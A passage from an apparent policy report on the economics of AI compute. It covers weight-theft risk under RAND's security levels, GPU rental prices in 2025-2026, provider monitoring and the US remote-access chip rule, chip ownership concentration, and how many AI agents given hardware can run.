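RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind them. The table's last column adds the number of 100-million-token tasks the same budget would buy at $344 each.

| Class | Example | People and time | Budget | Tasks the budget would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur hacker | 1 person, several days | $1,000 | 3 |
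| OC2 | Professional hacker working opportunistically | 1 person, several weeks | $10,000 | 29 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate | 10 people, several months | $1 million | 2,900 |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, one year | $10 million | 29,000 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | 2.9 million |

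Each class has a matching security level. A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, one at SL3 can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 can probably stop most standard state operations (OC4). RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that a developer at that level "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations (OC5). The most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

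According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A developer that stops at SL3 would remain vulnerable mainly to states, which can usually pay for a lot of inference.

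But the ability to steal weights and access to chips don't always go together. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because they already have access to the organisation, even though they may have far less money than a crime syndicate. A disgruntled researcher might be able to steal a model that they could never afford to run at scale. RAND also cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, but sanctions prevent it from openly buying large numbers of advanced chips.

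AI may also make theft possible for people with smaller budgets. Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. In 2026, three paid security researchers used Claude to enter OpenAI's internal systems in under three days, using under $3,000 of tokens, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026). That is within the OC2 budget, although entering a company's systems isn't the same as copying a model's weights.

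### The record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. But in 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited Meta's language model, which appeared online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral.

Several security failures have come to light since then, but none of the reports described here shows that anyone stole a leading model's weights. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that some employees had long worried about how widely technical details were available inside the company. OpenAI says it invests heavily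 in security, and in August an executive reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. The recorder and the employees' warnings are more relevant to the theft of research methods than to the theft of weights.

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, has claimed that China could take the companies' progress at any time. He put the chance that Chinese spies already work there at 90%. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*.

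The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of never became public. A state that used a stolen model privately would have little reason to reveal the theft, while activists who published one would be noticed immediately. The public record is therefore more likely to miss thefts by states with many chips than leaks by people who have none.

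### Whether theft matters less when inference costs more

Ord's claim that inference scaling makes securing weights somewhat less important is most convincing when the thief is a small group that wants to run a service or attack thousands of targets, because stealing a better model won't give the group the chips to run it at that scale.

A state with 100,000 accelerators doesn't face the same limit, and inference scaling can make better weights more valuable to it. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs 14 to 25 times as many tokens to get the same results. If the state's own model were that far behind, its chips could do only 1,900 to 3,400 of these tasks a day. With the stolen model, they could do 48,000. To do that many with its own model, the state would need at least 1.4 million accelerators.

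These numbers apply only to tasks that the weaker model can eventually do, and the gain would be smaller for a state just a few months behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, has grown more than tenfold a year. A tenfold gap is therefore a little less than a year of progress. A stolen model also wouldn't close the gap in chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so American companies could still run many more copies.

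People who work on AI security still treat theft by states as a major problem. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and officials ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets as the most important of the paper's priorities. The ranking doesn't separate weights from other assets, and some of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells AI security services.

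Small thieves may also find ways around their lack of chips. Criminal and state-linked groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victims' expense, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. An insider who steals the weights doesn't need to run the model, and can instead pass a copy to a state that has the chips or to the public. A developer that relaxed its security because a small thief couldn't run the model at scale would be relying on that thief not to share the weights.

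## Whether compute can simply be rented

A group with a copied model can rent servers instead of owning them. If anyone can rent accelerators by the hour, a company that owns 100,000 of them can do more work than a small group mainly because it has more money. Whether this holds depends on whether owners are willing to rent them out, what they charge and whom they refuse.

### Ways to rent

The smallest purchase is tokens from a company that hosts the model. The customer pays no entry cost but can only use the models the host offers.

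Someone who wants to run a private copy of a model rents a machine, usually a server with eight accelerators. On-demand customers pay a posted hourly price and can stop at any time. Spot customers rent spare capacity at a price that moves with demand, and the provider can take the machine back at short notice. Peer-to-peer marketplaces such as Akash Network list machines from many separate owners. Some customers have also sublet parts of their reserved clusters, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

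Larger customers reserve clusters under privately negotiated contracts. SemiAnalysis reports that these contracts make up most of the rental market by value. AI developers dominate the longest ones, which run for four or five years and often cover 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

No single source covers all these kinds of rental. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year contracts. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) uses spot prices from the data company Ornn. Akash Network (2026) quotes an index of the prices that 69 providers post, and *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) gives the new price list of Nebius, a cloud company. All prices in the table are per chip per hour.

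| Date | Kind of price | H100 | H200 | B200 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | – | – | SemiAnalysis |
| Early March 2026 | Spot | – | $2.03 | $2.31 | Tunguz |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | – | – | SemiAnalysis |
| Late April 2026 | Spot | – | $3.15 | $4.95 | Tunguz |
| August 2026 | Median on-demand price | $3.38 | $4.47 | $6.22 | Akash Network |
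| From 1 October 2026 | Nebius, on demand | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 | Asianet Newsable |

The indices can disagree widely. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that Silicon Data, another data company, put the B200 at just under $5 in January, more than twice Ornn's spot price in early March. But all these sources show prices rising during 2026. By October, H200 rents had risen 160% since January, B200 rents 120% and H100 rents 35%, according to Ornn data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

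These increases counteract the falling price of AI capability. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of a given result about threefold a year, or about 2.3-fold in nine months. H200 rents rose 2.6-fold over roughly the same period, so someone renting H200s would have paid slightly more in October than in January for the same result. Someone who could use H100s instead would have paid about 40% less.

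Rents have fallen sharply before. An H100 cost around $8 an hour in early 2024, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). That may not be a contract price, so it isn't exactly comparable with the $1.70 of October 2025, but contract terms alone can't easily explain so large a difference. The current shortage could also end with a sharp fall in rents, although Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, cites a Bank of America projection that demand will exceed supply through 2029.

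### What three budgets buy

The next table uses the H200 price of $6.88 an hour from 28 November 2026 and the usual 50 accelerator-hours for a task of 100 million tokens. The last column shows how many such tasks the same money would buy if we paid by the token instead, at the $46 per task that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2 in July.

| Budget | H200-hours | Equivalent | Tasks on rented chips | Tasks bought by the token |
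|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 145 | One eight-chip server for 18 hours | about 3 | about 22 |
| $100,000 | 14,500 | One server for 76 days | 290 | about 2,200 |
| $10 million | 1.45 million | 2,000 chips for a month | 29,000 | about 220,000 |

The figures for tasks on rented chips assume full batches, but an actor with $1,000 may not be able to fill them. A task that is one long chain of steps costs around $1,850 on a rented server, which exceeds that budget. Buying tokens from a host avoids this problem because the host fills its batches with other customers' requests.

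The number of tasks a renter can run depends almost as much on the date as on the budget. At the spot price of early March, $100,000 would have paid for 985 tasks on rented H200s instead of 290.

Richer customers also get lower prices. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reported in October 2026 that the H100's one-year contract price had risen 60% in a year, which implies about $2.72 an hour. Nebius charged $4.50 an hour on demand. At $2.72, a server with eight H100s costs about $191,000 for the year, so a small actor with $100,000 can't afford the contract and has to pay the higher on-demand price. A company with $10 million could rent about 420 H100s for a year under contract, compared with about 250 at Nebius's on-demand price.

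### Why owners sell

Chip owners have an economic reason to rent out idle chips, because they bear the purchase cost whether or not the chips are running. IntuitionLabs (2026) cites an August estimate of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight H200s, which comes to between $0.76 and $1.00 per chip-hour when spread over six years. An owner is better off renting out an idle chip at any price above the cost of electricity and other running costs than leaving it unused.

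An owner who uses a chip also gives up the rent it could have earned. If a customer would pay $6.88 for an hour on an H200 and the owner would get $5 of value from using it, the owner does better by renting it out. If most chips are available on these terms, owning them doesn't make access meaningfully cheaper, because every hour a company uses its own chip costs it $6.88 in lost income. A small actor with one valuable task can then outbid a hyperscaler that would use the same chips for less valuable work.

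Before late 2025, cloud companies had more spare chips, competed on price and tried to keep every machine busy before newer hardware reduced its value, according to SemiAnalysis. Even direct competitors sometimes sell computing power to each other. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts of it from SpaceX, whose AI business competes with Anthropic's. Hindustan Times valued the deal at up to $45 billion over the coming years.

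The argument shows that access to compute can be bought, but not that everyone can afford enough of it. In a competitive rental market, a $344,000 task would cost everyone the same, but a small actor with $100,000 still couldn't pay for it.

### Why owners hold back

Chip owners have no reason to rent out a chip when using it is worth more to them than the rent. SemiAnalysis thinks AI tools often return five to 10 times what they cost, and concludes that rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. If that is right, many hours of chip time are worth far more to a leading AI company than the current rent. SemiAnalysis earns money by helping AI companies find chips, so it has a financial interest in demand for them.

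Owners also have to consider what a competitor would do with the chips. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's chief executive spoke to Meta about obtaining more computing power in 2026, and that Meta decided not to provide any for the time being. Meta might lose more from a stronger Anthropic than it would gain in rent, so it could have reason to refuse even if Anthropic offered more than the chips were worth to Meta's own projects.

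Long contracts take chips off the rental market for years. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. AI companies were also renewing their contracts for older H100s and H200s, so those chips didn't return to the market when newer ones arrived. When SemiAnalysis looked for a cluster of 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had sold out.

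Compute prices don't always rise enough to end a shortage. On-demand providers usually keep prices fixed for long periods, so they run out of machines when demand rises. In March 2026 the average spot price was still low, but on-demand capacity had sold out for every kind of chip, and customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for each B200. During a shortage like this, the posted price is what a customer would pay if a machine were available.

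Cloud companies have used the shortage to ask for more commitment. Hindustan Times reports that they now often require multiyear contracts with as much as 30% paid upfront, and sometimes a guarantor who will pay if the startup can't. Smaller AI companies could previously rent clusters from Amazon without these conditions. Some startups have turned to providers with weak security, which is especially dangerous for companies whose business depends on keeping their weights secret.

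Even people who work for chip owners can't always get the computing power they want. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had moved some of the team's computing power to another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. An outside customer would usually be a lower priority than an internal team.

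Shortages also affect customers who buy tokens, because many token sellers rent their chips. According to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*, some of these sellers can no longer rent enough capacity and have started buying hardware.

### What a provider can see and refuse

Renting out compute gives the owner of the chips some control over the customer. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why governments find this attractive. Chips are physical, so their owners can restrict access to them and measure how much computation the chips do. Access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder to restrict.

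How much the owner of the compute can see depends on what it sells. A company that sells tokens processes every request and answer and can check them for signs of misuse. A company that rents out whole machines normally knows who holds the account, how they pay, how many chips they use and for how long. It can often see how much data enters and leaves, but not necessarily what the customer's model is writing. Either company can refuse a customer or close an account.

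*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines whether these powers could support regulation of inference. The September taxonomy covers 20 methods of monitoring, verifying and controlling how people use AI. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the basic technology commercially. The ratings concern whether the technology exists, so a method can receive the top rating without being reliable enough for a regulator.

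The high count also applies only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited to moderate skill. None of the 20 methods is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Retraining can remove a model's built-in controls, although a cloud company's external controls may still work. The taxonomy relies on evidence from four commercial providers and has no separate ratings for models that people run on their own machines. A second reviewer checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five.

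Customer checks are also harder to apply to inference than to training. A training run usually involves a large, identifiable customer who uses many chips for weeks. Inference can consist of millions of small requests, many generated by software. Ansari notes that inspecting each one would intrude much more on users' privacy.

Sastry and colleagues recommend that compute regulation leave out small-scale use, partly to protect privacy. They accept that dangerous uses that require little compute will probably need other measures. A harmful task that costs $344 is therefore among those a compute rule would be least likely to catch. Ord expects customer checks to become less effective anyway as more companies supply inference.

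### The American rule on remote access

For years, American export controls covered the sale of advanced chips much more clearly than their rental. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity wasn't an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Companies based in China couldn't buy the best American chips but could apparently rent them in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

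In mid-November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule intended to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's main test. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another listed country. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world and counts linked ones together.

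The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H200 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H200s.

At 50 accelerator-hours per 100-million-token task, 750 H200s could complete 360 tasks a day. Renting them for a year at November's price would cost about $45 million. The rule therefore applies to large companies and not to anyone who rents a few servers.

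Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are owned by companies in the listed countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects them to keep records of the data centre's checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before sending the chips. The rule also covers chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to a restricted customer. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

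Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a company may also need a licence when it uses rented chips to train or supply models for customers in the listed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also require a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) lists the same five countries.

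None of these legal summaries describes a duty to identify everyone who rents a chip. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The November rule depends mainly on who owns the customer and where its parent company is based, which reveals little about what the customer is doing.

The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export category for AI model weights. BIS had said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. Even so, the United States has extended its controls on compute while removing an unused control on weights. This is consistent with access to chips becoming more important, but American competition with China over chips would explain it equally well.

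The new rule may face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) describes a push in Congress to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill.

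Chip makers can impose their own limits on renting. ABP Live reports that Nvidia has indicated it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips therefore has a reason to refuse some Chinese customers it could legally serve.

### Who can rent enough

Renting is the closest substitute for owning compute when someone has only a few tasks and a lawful purpose. They can buy tokens or wait for a server, and paying several times an owner's cost matters little when the whole job costs a few hundred dollars. Someone who has stolen a closed model has to rent whole machines, and the provider can shut them off if it discovers the theft.

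Startups that need dozens or hundreds of chips have a harder time renting them. In 2025, a company backed by the investor Y Combinator wanted 120 chips for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. Renting 120 H200s for two months would cost about $1.2 million at the November price, which a well-funded startup could pay. Y Combinator responded by reserving a cluster for its companies. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) reports that many new startups in India have free cloud credits but wait three to four months for chips. A company racing a competitor may lose more from that delay than from the higher price.

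A startup that wants to serve millions of people also has to predict its demand years ahead. Instinct, an AI assistant company, raised $1 billion in September 2026, and its chief executive has wondered whether to reserve enough compute for 100 million users. If the users don't come, the contracts could bankrupt it, but if it reserves too little, it may have to turn users away. Meta, which offers a competing assistant, owns its data centres and can use spare chips for something else.

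Running a million tasks a month, each using 100 million tokens, would take about 69,000 accelerators. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows that a company can rent compute on roughly this scale, but only if it has billions of dollars and a seller willing to supply a competitor. A company that rents this much also holds compute, because it controls the chips until the contract ends.

Under the November rule, Chinese companies need an American licence to rent chips abroad on a large scale. They can still rent chips inside China. On 12 October, a buyer in Beijing offered 88,000 yuan a month for each H100 server, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. If each server has eight chips, that is about 15 yuan per chip-hour, or a little over $2 at seven yuan to the dollar. This is less than the one-year price of about $2.72 implied by SemiAnalysis's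 index, so a small Chinese customer may pay no more than an American one. But the buyer wanted only 16 to 32 servers, so the offer doesn't show whether anyone in China could rent 10,000.

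## Who owns the chips and who serves open-weight models

Anyone who rents compute depends on the companies that own it. If a few companies own most of the chips, they can decide who runs AI agents in large numbers, even when everyone has the weights. But if many companies compete to run the same open-weight model, their customers may get most of the benefit of the chips without owning any.

### Five companies own most of the chips

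Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips from chip makers' sales, company accounts and reports of large purchases. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. By this measure, it estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share consists of TPUs, which it designs itself.

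Economists often measure concentration by squaring each owner's percentage share and adding the results. If the remaining 29% belongs to many small owners, Google's 25% and the other four's combined 46% give a total between about 1,150 and 1,700, depending on how the four divide their share. US antitrust agencies have treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Ownership of AI chips is therefore concentrated, but not enough for one company to set the terms for everyone.

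These shares are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* usually counts chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which can be months before they start working in a data centre. It can't identify the owners of a significant minority of the chips, and its figures for Chinese companies leave out smuggled ones. The H100-equivalent also doesn't account for memory, which matters a lot for inference.

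The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% interval |
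|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the leading developers used a little over a third of it. The rest ran such things as other companies' models, advertising systems and scientific work. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories' share to grow, because their compute has been growing faster than the world's. Small actors would then find a smaller share of the world's compute outside those laboratories' control, although the total would also be larger.

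The stock is growing so fast that estimates for 2025 are already out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute in newly sold chips doubles every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### Capital spending in 2026

The largest chip owners are spending enough to stay ahead of almost everyone else. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the spending plans that four of them gave investors, which include buildings and other equipment as well as AI chips.

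| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply and that other companies had been late in delivering capacity Microsoft had expected (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers, so it competes with small renters for the same machines.

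The companies can't keep increasing their spending like this out of their own income. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, after a $36.4 billion surplus a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report. Google and Meta are now raising money from investors to pay for more data centres.

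New owners can still enter the market if they raise enough money. SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, and it rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google. A new owner this large gives other AI developers another supplier, but a startup can't invest on that scale.

### The chips in each country

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share includes chips made in China. The American share is about seven times as large, which is close to the ratio in Heim's chart and well below the 16-fold estimate from 80,000 Hours. Neither country's share matches what its companies can use, because American companies own data centres abroad and Chinese companies have rented chips in Southeast Asia.

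Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, but the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers use through foreign clouds. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

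China's own production is too small to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

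### How many agents the chips could run

The number of agents a chip can run depends on the model, the speed each agent needs and the type of chip. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests this by replaying recordings of agents fixing problems in public software projects, adding more agents until the system can no longer serve each one at a minimum speed (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). Each simulated agent works through one session after another, pausing for about a second while its tools run (*AA-AgentPerf Methodology*).

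The June 2026 results are for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. NVIDIA reports that at the slowest speed setting, one H200 could run 1.4 agents at once and one of its newer GB300s could run 57.5. NVIDIA says this setting requires at least 30 tokens a second, while Artificial Analysis says 20.

The difference between the chips is probably smaller in practice. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and warns that they may have more room for improvement. But much of the difference is real, because a GB300 rack connects 72 chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine. Each chip holds only a few of the model's experts and processes the tokens routed to them from many users, which keeps its batches full.

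The next table applies these results to a small firm and to OpenAI. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same peak speed.

| Who | Hardware | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm | One server with 8 H200s | 11 |
| Small firm | One rack with 72 GB300s | 4,140 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100-equivalents, if all were H200s | 2.4 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | The same electrical power, if all were GB300s | 58 million |

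The last row is based on OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Since a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, about 950 megawatts would go to the chips. NVIDIA reports 61,400 agents per megawatt of chip power for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200. The H200 figure gives about 2.5 million agents, close to the 2.4 million from counting chips. OpenAI had a mixture of chips, so its true capacity lay between the two rows. About half of its compute went to research and training in 2025, which would have left enough for at least 1.2 million agents.

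Using the same type of chip, OpenAI could run over 200,000 times as many agents as a firm with one H200 server, or about 14,000 times as many as a firm with a GB300 rack. But OpenAI has to divide its agents among around a billion users, while the firm can keep all of its agents for itself.

Anthropic has said that about 30,000 agents run at a time on one of its internal platforms. If its model needed as much computing power as DeepSeek V4 Pro, those agents would occupy about 520 GB300s, or just over seven racks. On H200s they would need about 21,400 chips, which is still less than 2% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A company with that much compute can give thousands of agents to its own researchers with little effect on its service to customers.

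A small firm would have trouble paying for even one rack. Nebius charged $8.50 an hour per chip for the older B200 in October 2026. At that price, a rack of 72 chips would cost $612 an hour, and GB300s would probably cost more. A budget of $100,000 would last just under a week. But each agent would cost only about 15 cents an hour, compared with $4.91 on H200s at November's rent. The small firm would therefore do best to use the newest systems briefly, usually by buying tokens from a company that runs them all the time.

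Counting chips in H100-equivalents may understate the advantage of owning the newest hardware. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Whoever can buy the newest racks first gains a larger share of inference capacity than of raw computing power.

### From the published weights to the user

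Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to open-weight models on their clouds, alongside closed ones. Smaller cloud companies such as Lambda also sell access to open-weight models, and developers such as DeepSeek sell access to their own.

Users may not know which model they are using. Fortune (2026) reported that when the programming company Cursor launched Composer 2, customers noticed that Cursor had built the model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A Cursor co-founder later said it had been a mistake not to mention this from the start.

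Most users have good reasons to leave the hosting to someone else. A firm whose employees use agents for 40 hours a week would leave its private server idle for three quarters of the time. At the usual $3.44 per million tokens with full use, its real cost would be

$3.44 ÷ (40 / 168) ≈ $14.45 per million tokens.

A host can pool demand from customers in different time zones. If it kept the same chips busy 70% of the time, each million tokens would cost it $4.91. It could also put more requests in each batch.

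Hosts also employ engineers to get more out of each chip. They can use some chips to read the input and others to write the output, since reading mostly requires arithmetic and writing mostly requires fast access to memory. They can also have a small model guess the next few tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. According to Artificial Analysis, the best ways of running DeepSeek V4 Pro improved almost daily after its release. A firm with one server would have to keep installing these improvements itself.

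Reusing earlier text is especially valuable for agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports cache hit rates above 95% in the data for SemiAnalysis's own agent benchmark. DeepSeek designed V4.1 Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model, for this kind of work. It needs only about 890 bytes of stored results per token, according to Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). An agent with 98,000 tokens of history would therefore take up about 87 megabytes, so one chip can keep the histories of hundreds of agents in memory. A small firm can benefit fully from this only if it has hundreds of agents to run.

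Small firms can at least copy some of the engineering. Artificial Analysis publishes the full settings behind each of its results, and in October 2026 DeepSeek began publishing the software it uses to serve its models. But good software isn't enough for a firm that can't rent a rack or keep one busy.

### Where the savings go

A host that rents its chips for r dollars an hour, processes X tokens a second on each chip and keeps them busy for a fraction u of the time has to charge at least

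r × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × X × u)

dollars per million tokens to cover its rent. Better software raises X and allows every host to charge less. When there are enough chips, competition between hosts should pass most of that saving to customers, which fits the fivefold yearly fall in price that Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight models.

During a shortage, the saving can go to the chip owners instead. If every host can produce twice as many tokens per chip, each chip is worth more, and hosts can bid up the rent r until much of the saving is gone. The rise in H200 rents during 2026 was enough to cancel the usual gains from better algorithms. Zhu's flat price index for the first half of the year fits this explanation, although the index is noisy and also covers closed models.

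Hyperscalers have an advantage because they both own chips and host models. At November's prices, a host that rents H200s pays more than five times what SemiAnalysis estimates they cost an owner. A hyperscaler can charge the same price per token as the renter and keep the difference, or charge less to win customers. But it has little reason to cut prices while it can rent out every spare chip.

Customers have also saved money by switching models. When DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash in October 2026, the cost of a typical agent task fell from 3.3 yuan to 1.3 yuan (about $0.46 to $0.18), Huxiu reports. DeepSeek didn't change the price of cached input. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November, used almost half as many tokens per attempt as before and cost 58% less per task, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. A company that halves the tokens used per task can serve twice as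 many customers with the same chips, so developers with few chips have the most reason to do so.

Developers responded quickly to the lower prices. In the second week of November 2026, those using OpenRouter used 59.2 trillion tokens of V4.1 Flash, four times as many as two months earlier. A week later, seven of the 10 most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and accounted for 89% of the top 10's tokens. DeepSeek alone had 53.5%. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, so these shares probably overstate DeepSeek's popularity among businesses that use a single cloud company.

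### DeepSeek's shortage of chips

DeepSeek had more users than it could serve. From 16 November 2026, it limited the length of free users' conversations and their daily use so that it could give more compute to paying customers. OhmyNews attributes the limits to a shortage of chips and data centres. Anyone could still download the weights, but that didn't help free users who had no chips to run them on.

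Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped shipping even the products it was licensed to sell to China, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The rule that restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips that month also tightened controls on the factories that make and package chips, according to National Law Review. Chinese designers will now find it harder to have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. Designers who lose access to TSMC have few alternatives, because it makes almost every leading AI chip.

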